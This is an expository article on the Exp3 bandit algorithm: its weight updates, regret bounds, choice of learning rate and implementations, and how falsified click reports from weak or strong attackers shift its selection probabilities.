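# The Exp3 bandit algorithm under falsified losses: weight updates, exposure to manipulation and the choice of learning rate

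## The bandit problem and who can falsify its feedback

Exp3 (short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") is an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options and learns only the outcome of the one it chose. The problem's name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed Exp3 for settings where no statistical model of the payoffs can be relied on. Their example was a sender choosing routes for packets through a network, where a route's performance may drift or jump in ways that no fixed distribution describes.

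Suppose a shop's website recommends one of two products, A or B, to each visitor. Each product is an *arm*, so the number of arms K is 2. Each visitor is a *round*, and the number of rounds is the *horizon* T, say 10,000. In every round, each arm has a *loss* between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). Here, a product's loss is 0 if the visitor would click on it when shown it, and 1 otherwise, so even the product that isn't shown has a loss. In each round, the learner draws an arm at random according to its current *selection probabilities*, sees only that arm's loss, and adjusts the probabilities before the next visitor arrives. It never learns the other arm's loss.

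### Regret, and why the learner must randomize

Suppose that A would have earned 5,000 clicks if the site had shown it to all 10,000 visitors, and B only 1,000. The total losses are then 5,000 for A and 9,000 for B. *Regret* is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single arm:

R = E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Here ℓₜ(a) is the loss of arm a in round t, aₜ is the arm drawn, and the expectation is over the learner's random draws. A learner with an expected total loss of 5,150 has a regret of 150, meaning that it gets 150 fewer clicks on average than it would by always choosing A, the better arm.

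The definition is clear only if the true losses do not depend on the learner's choices. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, assume that the environment fixes every loss of every arm before the first round. If the losses could depend on the learner's choices, "what A would have earned" would not be a fixed quantity, because showing A in every round might have changed the later losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, warn that the form of regret most theorems bound has no natural interpretation in that case.

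Some loss is unavoidable while the learner is finding out which arm is better, so the usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, which drives the regret per round towards zero. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) gives the standard regret bound for Exp3 as √(2TK ln K). With two products, the bound is about 167 clicks over 10,000 visitors (1.7% of rounds) and about 1,665 over a million (0.17%). It can't be improved much, because Auer and colleagues proved that for any learner there are arms on which the expected regret is of order √(KT).

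The bound holds for any sequence of true losses, and no deterministic learner can match it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof for payoffs, which carries over to losses. Anyone who knows a deterministic learner's rule can work out which product it will show next. Suppose that in every round the environment gives that product a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner's total loss is then T. The two products' totals add up to T, so one of them is at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2, or 5,000 clicks out of 10,000. Hartline's learner sees the payoffs of all arms after each round, so a bandit learner, which has less information, can do no better.

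Random draws defeat this construction provided that, as Sato and Ito specify, the environment fixes the round's losses before it learns which arm was drawn. It may still know the algorithm and the whole history of play. If it could wait for the draw, it could assign a loss of 1 to the drawn product and 0 to the other, just as if it had predicted the learner's choice.

Exp3 is still used, partly in settings where nobody is trying to deceive it. *BanditSpec* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a cheap method drafts the next few tokens (words or word fragments) and a large language model checks them together. Each drafting method is an arm, and its loss falls as the large model accepts more of the draft. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on a mixed benchmark, the Exp3 version produced 102 tokens per second, against 98 for the best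 single drafting method and 36 with no drafting. Another bandit algorithm, which assumes that each arm has a stable average, reached 106 and also did better in nearly all the other tests. Hou and colleagues conclude that the task is fairly benign and state that it has no explicit adversary.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, used an Exp3 variant to adjust the mix of training data for a language model during training. The arms are seven sources of text, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. On 30 billion tokens, the resulting model had a log perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 3.429, compared with 3.584 under fixed proportions, with about 2.3% more computing time. According to the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), the variant uses a moving average of recent rewards, whereas standard Exp3 adds up its estimates over all rounds. False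 feedback therefore loses influence over time in the variant, as true feedback does, but stays in the sum in standard Exp3.

### The environment and the attacker

So far, the learner has seen the true losses. The *environment* is whatever produces them, such as the visitors' tastes, the season or the price. An *attacker* is a separate party who changes a loss before the learner sees it, producing a *falsified loss*. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) studies a problem with both, in which an adversarial environment fixes the true payoffs in advance and an attacker with a limited budget tampers with them during play.

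The standard example comes from online advertising. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that repeatedly runs searches that trigger a certain ad and never clicks on it. The ad looks weak, though real people find it as attractive as before, and its competitor gets the space.

Textbooks describe Exp3 as withstanding an adversary, but the adversary in the original analysis controls the true payoffs, and robustness to false reports is a different property. If an attacker hides every click on product A, the reports give A a total loss of 10,000 and B its true loss of 9,000, so B appears to be the best arm. Ma and Zhou observe that when the attacker fixes the false losses in advance, running a bandit algorithm under attack is equivalent to running it in a world where those losses are real. The regret bound therefore still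 holds, but only for regret calculated from the reported losses. A learner that showed B to all 10,000 visitors would have zero regret under the reported losses and a regret of 4,000 clicks under the true ones.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, give two reasons why treating the false losses as part of the environment does not save the guarantee. One, which also applies to the shop, is that the regret that matters is measured on clean payoffs. The other is specific to linear bandits, where each arm's payoff must be a linear function of known features but a false report need not be.

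Definitions of regret vary, so anyone comparing published bounds should check this first. Lykouris and colleagues score both the learner and the best arm on the altered payoffs. Yang and colleagues score the learner on the altered payoffs and the best arm on the true ones. This suits one of their examples, a denial-of-service attack on a network route, because the attacker's dummy packets really do slow the traffic. When an attacker hides a click, however, the customer has still visited the product page, so the right measure is regret on the true losses, which is what *regret* means from here on. Yang and colleagues' version differs from this one only in the learner's total, so the two differ by at most the total change the attacker made to the payoffs of the arms drawn.

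### Weak and strong attackers, and two ways to count a budget

Attackers differ in what they know when they act. A *weak attacker* fixes the change to every arm's loss before the learner draws an arm. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, such an attacker still knows all earlier rounds, the current true payoffs and the learner's current selection probabilities, and lacks only the outcome of the draw. A *strong attacker* sees which arm the learner drew and then decides on the change. Yang and colleagues call the two kinds of attack oblivious and targeted, respectively. For a recommender, the strong attacker seems the safer assumption, because a click-fraud bot that loads the page can see which product is shown before deciding whether to click.

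Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, point out that a strong attacker's behaviour after the draw can always be written as a plan made before it, such as hiding the click if A comes up and leaving it alone if B does. Carrying out the plan after the draw produces the same reports as fixing both changes beforehand. The strong attacker differs from one who must act before the draw in how one counts the *corruption budget* C, the total size of the changes the attacker may make.

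For a weak attacker, the count is the sum over all rounds of the largest planned change to any arm, whether or not that arm is drawn. For a strong attacker, it includes only the changes to the arms drawn. Liu and colleagues write C∞ for the first count and C for the second. The two can differ after just three rounds. Suppose that in each round the visitor would have clicked on A but not on B, so the true losses are 0 for A and 1 for B.

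| Round | True losses (A, B) | Planned reports (A, B) | Arm drawn | Largest change | Change to drawn arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | B | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | **3** | **2** |

In round 2 the attacker planned to hide a click on A, but the site showed B, so there was nothing to hide. The weak count includes this planned change, while the strong count leaves it out. In round 3 the plan alters both arms, hiding a click on A and inventing one on B, but the weak count still rises by only 1 because it uses the larger change, not the sum. The strong count can never exceed the weak one, since the change to the drawn arm is at most the largest change.

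Over a long run, the gap can become very large. Suppose A's selection probability has fallen to 0.02, every visitor would click on A, and the attacker plans to hide each of those clicks for 10,000 rounds. The weak count is 10,000, while the strong count is about 200 because the site shows A to only about one visitor in fifty. A budget of 200 therefore allows much less corruption in a theorem about weak attackers than in one about strong attackers. This plan fits the strong budget on average but requires fifty times the weak one. Which count fits a real system depends on what limits the attacker. The strong count fits someone who pays per fake or suppressed click, and with losses of 0 and 1 it is the number of clicks hidden or invented. The weak count is closer to the position of someone who must pay up front to cover every visitor, whichever product appears.

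A weak attacker can predict which arm a deterministic learner will pick and plan to change only that arm's loss, so the two counts coincide. Liu and colleagues use this to show that, in linear bandits, deterministic learners cannot achieve the better guarantee available against weak attackers. If the learner randomizes, the weak attacker has to use budget on arms the learner doesn't pick.

### What the attacker is after

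In Yang and colleagues' work, the attacker wants to raise the learner's regret by misleading it into playing bad arms. The victim is the site's operator, who loses clicks, and the natural measure of damage is regret on the true losses.

Ma and Zhou study an attacker with a different aim, which is to have one particular arm, the *target arm*, played as often as possible while keeping the total change to the losses small, counting only changes to the drawn arms. In their example, two products attract clicks equally well and a fair recommender would show each about half the time, but the seller of one wants all of the space. When the target is much worse than the alternative, as B is in the shop, promoting it serves both aims, because the site loses clicks. When the products are equally good, showing the target to every visitor produces no regret, so a low-regret guarantee does nothing to prevent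 it. The operator gets as many clicks as before, but the other seller is harmed because its product is no longer shown.

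## Computing the Exp3 update by hand

An attacker can reach Exp3 only through the loss reported for the arm drawn, so the effect of a false report depends on what the algorithm does with that one number. Exp3 keeps a positive *weight* for each arm. All weights start at 1, which makes every arm equally likely in the first round. In the version that Sato and Ito set out, each round then goes as follows:

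1. Divide each arm's weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are the selection probabilities p.
2. Draw an arm at random with these probabilities.
3. Observe the loss ℓ of the arm drawn.
4. Divide that loss by the arm's selection probability. The result, ℓ/p, is the *importance-weighted estimate* of the arm's loss. For every other arm the estimate is zero.
5. Multiply the drawn arm's weight by exp(−η × estimate), where η is the *learning rate*.
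6. Leave the other weights alone.

Weights never rise in this version. If the visitor clicks, the loss is 0, the multiplier is exp(0) = 1 and the probabilities do not change. A product's probability rises only when the site shows the other product and the visitor ignores it, because this shrinks the sum in step 1.

An arm's weight is exp(−η × L̂), where L̂ is the sum of its estimated losses so far. The probabilities of choosing each arm depend only on the differences in L̂ between arms. If one arm's L̂ exceeds another's by 1/η, its weight is smaller by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

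### One missed click at two probabilities

Suppose η is 0.1, the site shows product A, and the visitor doesn't click, so the loss is 1. The table shows the update for two starting probabilities. The weights are scaled to add up to 1 before the update, which doesn't change the probabilities.

| | A starts at 0.5 | A starts at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed loss | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate (loss ÷ probability) | 2 | 20 |
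| Multiplier, exp(−0.1 × estimate) | 0.819 | 0.135 |
| Weights of A and B before | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Weights of A and B after | 0.409 and 0.5 | 0.0068 and 0.95 |
| A's new selection probability | **0.450** | **0.007** |

After the missed click, A loses a tenth of its visitors if it started at 0.5, but drops from one visitor in 20 to about one in 141 if it started at 0.05. If the site then showed A again and the visitor ignored it, the estimate would be 141 and A's probability would drop to about five in a billion.

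A's probability recovers a little each time a visitor ignores B, and it takes about 20 ignored showings of B to raise it from 0.007 back to 0.05.

### Why the estimate is right on average, and how noisy it is

Write ℓ̂ₜ(a) for the estimate of arm a's loss in round t. The learner draws a with probability pₜ(a), in which case the estimate is ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a), and otherwise the estimate is zero. Its expected value, given everything that happened in earlier rounds, is therefore

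E[ℓ̂ₜ(a)] = pₜ(a) × ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) + (1 − pₜ(a)) × 0 = ℓₜ(a).

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the reported loss for every arm, even those the learner rarely draws. This requires every arm to have a selection probability above zero, which exponential weights guarantee, and each arm's reported loss not to depend on which arm is drawn in that round.

Exp3 scores an unseen arm as zero, the best possible loss, and dividing the observed loss by p offsets this exactly on average. Suppose that A's probability is 0.05 and every visitor ignores both products. The site shows A in 5% of cases, and the logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's then falls by 2. It shows B in the other 95%, where B's estimated loss is 1/0.95 = 1.053 and the logarithm rises by 0.105. The average fall (0.05 × 2) and the average rise (0.95 × 0.105) are both 0.1, so on average neither of these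 equally bad products gains on the other. But a single round raises A's probability to 0.055 in 19 cases out of 20 and cuts it to 0.007 in the remaining one.

The variance measures this noise. As Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calculates, the expected square of the estimate is ℓ²/p. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var[ℓ̂ₜ(a)] = ℓₜ(a)² × (1/pₜ(a) − 1).

For a loss of 1, the variance is 1 at a probability of 0.5, 19 at 0.05 and 999 at 0.001. It grows without bound as the probability approaches zero.

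### The regret bound for honest feedback

Despite this noise, Exp3's expected regret has a simple bound when the reported losses are true. For any constant learning rate,

R ≤ ln K/η + ηTK/2.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* proves a more general version, in which the learning rate may decrease over time. With a constant rate, the argument reduces to bounding the sum of the weights from above and below.

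**Upper bound.** Let Wₜ be the sum of the weights at the start of round t, so that W₁ = K. During the round, this sum changes by the factor

Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−η ℓ̂ₜ(a)).

For any x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. The factor is therefore at most

1 − η Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a) + (η²/2) Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

Only the drawn arm aₜ has a nonzero estimate, so both sums collapse to a single term. The sum of pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a) is just ℓₜ(aₜ), the loss the learner incurred. The sum with the squares is ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ). Let V be the sum of the weights after the last round. Taking logarithms, using ln(1 + x) ≤ x and adding up all T rounds gives

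ln V ≤ ln K − η Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) + (η²/2) Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ).

V is at least the final weight of any single arm k, which is exp(−η L̂(k)), so we get the lower bound ln V ≥ −η L̂(k).

**Combining them.** Putting the two bounds together and dividing by η gives

Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − L̂(k) ≤ ln K/η + (η/2) Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ).

We take expectations, with k as the best arm. Because the estimates are unbiased, the expected value of L̂(k) is the arm's true total loss, and the left side becomes the regret. On the right, arm a contributes ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a) with probability pₜ(a), so the probabilities cancel and each round adds Σₐ ℓₜ(a)² on average. No loss exceeds 1, so this sum is at most K, and the bound follows.

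Replacing L̂(k) with the true loss of the best arm requires honest feedback, so when some reported losses are false, the bound covers only regret on the reported losses.

Very large estimates don't ruin the bound because pₜ(a) cancels. An arm with a probability of 0.001 can produce an estimate of 1,000, but the learner draws it only about once in a thousand rounds, and the resulting update moves at most a thousandth of the total probability. Orabona describes a cruder proof that bounds each round's contribution using the square of the largest estimate, without weighting it by the arm's probability. This leaves a term of order 1/p, which stays under control only if the learner tries every arm at some minimum rate. The best guarantee from this proof grows as T^(3/4), or about 31,600 at a million rounds if one ignores constants and the number of arms, compared with 1,000 for a bound that grows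 as √T.

### The textbook learning rate

The two terms of the bound pull in opposite directions. A small η makes ln K/η large, since the learner takes a long time to move away from equal probabilities. A large η makes ηTK/2 large, since each noisy estimate then moves the probabilities further. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives −ln K/η² + TK/2 = 0, and therefore

η = √(2 ln K/(TK)).

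At this learning rate, both terms equal √(TK ln K/2), and their sum is the standard bound quoted earlier, √(2TK ln K). For two products and a million visitors, η is 0.000833 and each term is about 833, which gives the earlier figure of 1,665 clicks.

The worked example's rate of 0.1 is 120 times larger than 0.000833 and would be the textbook choice for a run of only 69 visitors. At 0.000833, a missed click lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.4996, or from 0.05 to 0.0492, and A's estimated total loss has to exceed B's by about 1,200 before A's weight is 2.7 times smaller than B's. A later section discusses whether an operator who expects false reports should choose a different rate.

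The formula assumes losses between 0 and 1. If they range from 0 to L instead, Orabona divides the learning rate by L, and the regret bound grows by a factor of L. Running Exp3 on losses between 0 and 100 without this adjustment amounts to using a learning rate 100 times too high.

### The original reward form

Auer and colleagues stated Exp3 for rewards, where 1 is best and 0 is worst. A loss is 1 minus the reward, so the reward and loss versions address the same problem, but they are different algorithms and respond differently to the same click. The original version has a single parameter γ between 0 and 1, which sets both the learning rate and an *exploration floor*, a minimum selection probability for every arm. The learner draws an arm according to the weights with probability 1 − γ and uniformly at random with probability γ, so every arm's probability is at least γ/K.

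| | Loss form | Original reward form |
|---|---|---|
| Observed number | loss ℓ | reward x = 1 − ℓ |
| Selection probability p | weight ÷ sum of weights | (1 − γ) × weight ÷ sum of weights + γ/K |
| Multiplier for the drawn arm's weight | exp(−η ℓ/p) | exp((γ/K) x/p) |
| Effect of a click | none | the shown product's weight rises |
| Effect of no click | the shown product's weight falls | none |
| Largest change to a weight in one round | unlimited | a factor of e, about 2.72 |
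| Regret bound, K = 2 and T = 1,000,000 | 1,665 | about 3,090 |

With two arms, the learning rate is γ/2, so γ must be 0.2 to match the rate of 0.1 in the worked example. The exploration floor is then also 0.1. If A has 5% of the total weight, its selection probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14. When the site shows A and the visitor clicks, the estimated reward is 7.1, A's weight doubles, and its selection probability rises to 0.178. If the visitor doesn't click, the weights stay the same. Hiding a click therefore prevents A's weight from rising in the reward form, but lowers it in the loss form.

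Auer and colleagues added the floor so that the learner would keep trying every arm. Otherwise it might give up on a good arm after a few poor early rewards and never see the larger ones that came later. Their proof also needs the floor, because its exponents are positive and it uses the inequality exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x², which holds only for x up to 1. With every probability at least γ/K, an estimate can be at most K/γ, so the exponent never exceeds 1. The loss form doesn't need the floor for this purpose because its exponents are negative or zero, where the simpler inequality always holds. Orabona credits Gilles Stoltz with observing in 2005 that Exp3 works without the floor.

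For the reward form, Auer and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

(e − 1)γG + K ln K/γ,

where G is the total reward of the best arm. The operator doesn't know G in advance but may know some upper limit g on it. Choosing γ = √(K ln K/((e − 1)g)), or 1 if this comes out larger, gives a bound of about 2.63 √(gK ln K). With no better information, g is simply T. For two products and a million visitors, γ is then 0.0009, and the floor guarantees each product about 450 showings on average.

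The bound of 3,090 is larger than the loss form's 1,665, but it shrinks when clicks are rare. If the operator can be sure that no product would attract more than 100,000 clicks, γ rises to 0.0028 and the bound falls to about 980. By this calculation, the reward form has the better guarantee whenever the operator can be sure that the best product's click rate is below about 29%. Many real click rates are far lower, so the original form is still useful in practice.

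Both bounds concern expected regret, and an individual run can turn out much worse. In the reward form, the floor limits the variance of a single estimate, but Auer and colleagues calculate that at the recommended γ that variance can still be of order √T. Over all rounds, the variance of the learner's total reward is then about T^(3/2), so the regret in a single run might be as large as T^(3/4). The loss form has no floor, so it has no such limit on the variance. If an operator runs Exp3 once, on one stream of visitors, the regret can exceed 1,665 even if nobody is tampering with the clicks.

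Software libraries use the name Exp3 for different versions, so anyone judging a deployed learner needs to check which one it runs. The optimization solver SCIP implements the reward form, with γ controlling the share of uniform random choices. The Python library SMPyBandits (*Source code for Policies.Exp3*) also uses rewards, and has an option to skip dividing by the selection probability. With that option, an arm's estimated total depends on how often the learner has drawn it, and the proof above no longer applies.

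### Very small weights and faster implementations

In the loss form, the weights shrink throughout the run, and a computer can eventually round them to zero. If A's total loss is 500,000 after a million visitors at the textbook rate, its weight is near exp(−416), or about 10⁻¹⁸¹. Double precision can represent this number because its smallest positive value is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, but single precision rounds it to zero because its smallest is about 10⁻⁴⁵. With ten million visitors and the same click rate, the exponent is about −1,316, and double precision also rounds the weight to zero. Once every weight is zero, step 1 divides zero by zero.

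The remedy is to store the estimated total losses L̂ instead of the weights. Before computing the probabilities, the program subtracts the smallest L̂ from all of them, so the leading arm has a weight of exactly 1. This leaves the ratios between the weights, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Sato and Ito warn that their published code uses raw weights only for illustration, and recommend working with logarithms or rescaling the weights from time to time. SMPyBandits rescales them after every round. If the weights still add up to roughly zero, it resets all arms to equal probability, which avoids a crash but discards everything the learner has learned.

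The obvious implementation goes through all K arms in every round, so speed matters with many thousands of products, though not with two. In December 2025, Sato and Ito published two faster implementations that produce exactly the same selection probabilities and therefore keep the same regret bound.

One method stores the weights at the ends of a binary tree, where each branching point holds the sum of the weights below it. Suppose four arms have weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The program draws a random number between 0 and the total of 1, say 0.62. The left half of the tree holds 0.5, which is less than 0.62, so the program subtracts 0.5 and goes right with 0.12. The third arm's weight of 0.3 is more than 0.12, so the program draws that arm. After updating the arm's weight, the program only needs to change the sums on the path back to the top. With 1,024 arms, this takes ten steps down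 and ten back up.

The other uses the *alias method*, which packs the weights into K equal bins with at most two arms in each. To draw an arm, the program picks a bin at random and then one of the arms in it, which takes the same time however many arms there are. The bins don't update as the weights change, so the program rebuilds them every K rounds. Between rebuilds, it draws an arm from the old bins and accepts it with a probability equal to the arm's current weight divided by its weight at the last rebuild. If it rejects the arm, it draws again. The ratio can't exceed 1 because weights in the loss form never rise. Sato and Ito prove that the program needs fewer than 7.4 attempts per draw on average if T is at least 2K ln K. In shorter runs, the regret bound exceeds T and guarantees nothing anyway.

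A learner may also have to choose from a continuous range, such as all possible prices. *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) divides a d-dimensional range into a grid of (1/μ)^d cells of width μ and runs Exp3 on it. Each round takes time of order d log^d(1/μ) + d³, which is far less than the number of cells when the grid is fine and has only a few dimensions.

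All these calculations assume that the operator knows the horizon. If the horizon is unknown, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* replaces T with the current round number t and uses η = √(ln K/(tK)), for a bound of 2√(TK ln K), or 2,355 in the example. The program then has to recompute every weight from its L̂ whenever η changes. Sato and Ito caution against using a smaller η in step 5 instead, because old losses would then count for more than recent ones. They suggest changing the rate only once every K rounds, which keeps their faster methods usable and adds K√(ln K) to the bound, or less than two clicks with two products.

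## Tracing a falsified loss through the selection probabilities

Suppose a visitor clicks on product A and an attacker hides the click. The true loss is 0, but the learner receives a loss of 1. Write c for the change, which is +1 here. Inventing a click that never happened is a change of −1. Exp3 divides whatever loss it receives by the selection probability p of the arm drawn, so the estimate becomes

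(ℓ + c)/p = ℓ/p + c/p.

The false report adds c/p to the arm's estimated total loss L̂, where it stays for the rest of the run. The arm's weight is then exp(−ηc/p) times what it would have been with an honest report. One hidden click adds 2 to A's total if the site shows A to half of its visitors, and 1,000 if it shows A to one visitor in a thousand.

When designing a more robust algorithm, Yang and colleagues single out the weakness that an attacker needs only a small change to make the learner badly underestimate an arm with a small selection probability. Di and Gu show that in linear bandits, changing an arm's own report by one unit can shift its estimate by up to 1/p, where p is the arm's selection probability. The shift is exactly 1/p when the arm's features are orthogonal to all the other arms' features. In the ordinary bandit problem, one arm's loss gives no information about another's,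 so every arm is subject to the full 1/p shift.

A single false report still has a limited immediate effect on an arm's share of visitors. Ma and Zhou prove that after a round, the drawn arm's probability is at least p × (1 − η × estimate), which equals p minus η times the reported loss, so one report can lower it by at most η. That is ten percentage points at the worked example's rate of 0.1, and less than a tenth of a point at the textbook rate for a million visitors (0.000833). For a rare arm, though, η may be most of its probability. If p equals η, a false loss of 1 divides the arm's weight by e, and if p is a tenth of η, it divides the weight by about 22,000. At the textbook rate, a hidden click drastically reduces the weight of an arm that the site shows to fewer than about one visitor in 1,200.

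### What a shift costs each attacker

A weak attacker has to commit before the draw. Suppose A's selection probability is 0.01, the current visitor would click on A, and the attacker plans to hide that click. With probability 0.01 the site shows A, and the false report adds 100 to A's estimated total. With probability 0.99 the site shows B and the plan has no effect. On average, the plan adds

p × c/p + (1 − p) × 0 = c,

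or 1 in this case. As Di and Gu explain, the factor of 1/p cancels because the large estimate occurs only as often as the learner draws the arm. A weak attacker gets an average shift of one for each unit of budget, however rare the arm is.

A strong attacker can do nothing while the site shows B and wait for A, which takes about 100 rounds on average. When A comes up, the attacker hides the click, which uses one unit of budget and adds the full 1/p = 100 to A's total estimated loss.

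Liu and colleagues showed that a plan made before the draw can produce the same reports, so seeing the draw first doesn't make the reports more damaging. The only difference is the total corruption, which is about 100 for a weak attacker causing the same shift.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that an attacker who acts after the draw defeats the purpose of randomizing, and name Exp3 as an example. In their illustration, an attacker makes the best arm look worse than the runner-up whenever the learner plays it. An attacker who acts after the draw has to corrupt the best arm only in those rounds, which may number as few as log T, depending on the algorithm. One who acts before the draw has to corrupt it in all T rounds to get the same result.

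### Why the false losses might as well be real

Knowing what Exp3's guarantee still covers during an attack helps to measure the harm to the operator. That coverage follows from an equivalence that Ma and Zhou observed between false losses and real ones. If a list contains a false loss for every arm in every round, the learner receives the same reports whether an attacker substitutes these entries for the true losses or the environment really produces them. Given the same random numbers, it therefore draws the same arms. This holds for any bandit algorithm, because the learner sees only the drawn arm's loss and has nothing to check it against.

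The attacker doesn't need to know the true losses in advance, even if the list depends on them. For example, the list might set A's loss to 1 in every round and keep B's true losses. The attacker then reports 1 whenever the site shows A and passes on the true loss whenever it shows B. The attacker never has to fill in the entries for arms that the learner doesn't draw.

Ma and Zhou fix the list before play begins, but Exp3's regret bound needs less than that. Its proof relies on the estimates being unbiased, which they are as long as the entries for a round do not depend on that round's draw. They may depend on everything that happened earlier. Since a strong attacker's behaviour can also be written as a plan made before the draw, the bound covers both kinds of attacker. Write ℓ̃ₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a) + cₜ(a) for the planned report on arm a in round t. For any fixed arm k,

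E[ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(aₜ) ] − E[ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(k) ] ≤ √(2TK ln K).

The right side is the same with or without an attacker. The reports must lie between 0 and 1, so the operator should reject or clip any value outside that range.

### From the guarantee to the true regret

Now let k be the arm that is best under the true losses. Substituting ℓₜ(a) = ℓ̃ₜ(a) − cₜ(a) into the definition of regret gives

R = E[ Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(k) ] − E[ Σₜ cₜ(aₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ cₜ(k) ].

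The guarantee bounds the first term. Replacing the changes with their absolute values gives

R ≤ √(2TK ln K) + E[ Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)| ] + E[ Σₜ |cₜ(k)| ].

The true regret is therefore at most Exp3's regret guarantee, plus the changes to the losses of the arms played, plus the changes the attacker prepared for the best arm's losses, including in rounds when the learner didn't play it.

**Weak attacker.** The weak budget counts the largest planned change in each round, so neither of the last two terms of the exact formula can exceed C, and the attacker adds at most 2C. With a budget of 500 and a million visitors, the bound rises from 1,665 to 2,665 clicks. To approach 2C, the attacker has to make the best arm look worse and the played arm look better in the same round, for instance by hiding a click on A and inventing one on B. An attacker who only hides clicks on A adds at most C, because these two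 terms cancel in rounds where the site shows A.

Liu and colleagues consider it easy to get regret of order √(KT) + C against weak attackers, because any standard algorithm will do if it tolerates losses that depend on earlier play. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) takes a similar approach when the true losses come from a fixed distribution. It defines regret on the corrupted losses and notes that a bound on this regret immediately gives a bound for the losses before corruption.

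A strong attacker's budget limits the total change to the losses of the arms played, so the middle term is still at most C. The last term has no such limit. If the attacker plans to change the best arm's loss by cₜ(k), the expected use of the budget in that round is only pₜ(k) × |cₜ(k)|, but the bound includes all of |cₜ(k)|.

In the shop, half of all visitors would click on A and a tenth would click on B. Suppose that A's selection probability has fallen to 0.01 and stays there for a million visitors while the attacker hides every click on A. The plan covers the 500,000 clicks A would get if every visitor saw it, but the site shows A so rarely that the attacker has to hide only about 5,000. The last term of the bound is 500,000, which is more than the 400,000 clicks the shop would lose by showing B to everyone, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Doubling the number of visitors would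 double the last term. The budget grows more slowly if A's probability keeps falling.

Yang and colleagues show that a strong attacker whose budget grows only slightly faster than √T can make Exp3's regret grow almost as fast as T. A useless upper bound alone would not prove that the damage can be this large.

Wang and colleagues, whose attacker acts after the draw, note that regret on the corrupted payoffs and regret on the true ones differ by at most 2C. This bound does not by itself give Exp3 the same protection against a strong attacker as against a weak one. Under the strong budget, it holds only if arms the learner did not draw keep their true payoffs in the corrupted record. An arm's corrupted loss then depends on whether the learner drew it, so Exp3's estimates are no longer unbiased for that record. Suppose every visitor would click on A, A's probability is 0.01 and the attacker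 hides each click it can. A's loss in this record averages 0.01 per round, while Exp3's estimate of it averages 1. If the record instead includes the planned changes for every arm, Exp3's guarantee holds again, but the two regrets can then differ by far more than 2C.

### One false report in the two forms of Exp3

The table compares false and honest reports in the loss form and the original reward form. There are two products, and the learning rate is 0.1 in the loss form, which matches γ = 0.2 in the reward form. The site has just shown A, whose selection probability was 0.14.

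| The visitor's action | Report | A's new probability, loss form | A's new probability, reward form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Click (honest) | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Clicks | No click (hidden) | 0.074 | 0.140 |
| Ignores A | No click (honest) | 0.074 | 0.140 |
| Ignores A | Click (invented) | 0.140 | 0.178 |

In the loss form, an invented click can only keep A's weight from falling, and in the reward form, a hidden click can only keep it from rising. Compared with the honest report, the false one changes A's weight by the same factor in both forms, about 2.04, because the learning rate and the selection probability are the same.

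The loss and reward forms differ when an arm is rarely selected. In the loss form, A's probability can fall to 0.01, where one hidden click divides its weight by 22,000 and leaves it with about one visitor in two million. In the reward form with γ = 0.2, A's probability never falls below 0.1, so an invented click multiplies A's weight by at most e, and hiding a click deprives A of at most the same increase.

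In the reward form, an attacker can raise a rarely shown target arm directly by inventing clicks on it. In the loss form, the target rises only when the site shows another arm and receives a bad report about that arm. If the target has 5% of the visitors and its competitor has 95%, one hidden click on the competitor adds 1/0.95, about 1.05, to the competitor's estimated total loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, this raises the target's probability from 0.05 to only 0.055. Dividing by p therefore helps an attacker keep a rare arm down with few false reports, but barely helps in pulling down a popular one.

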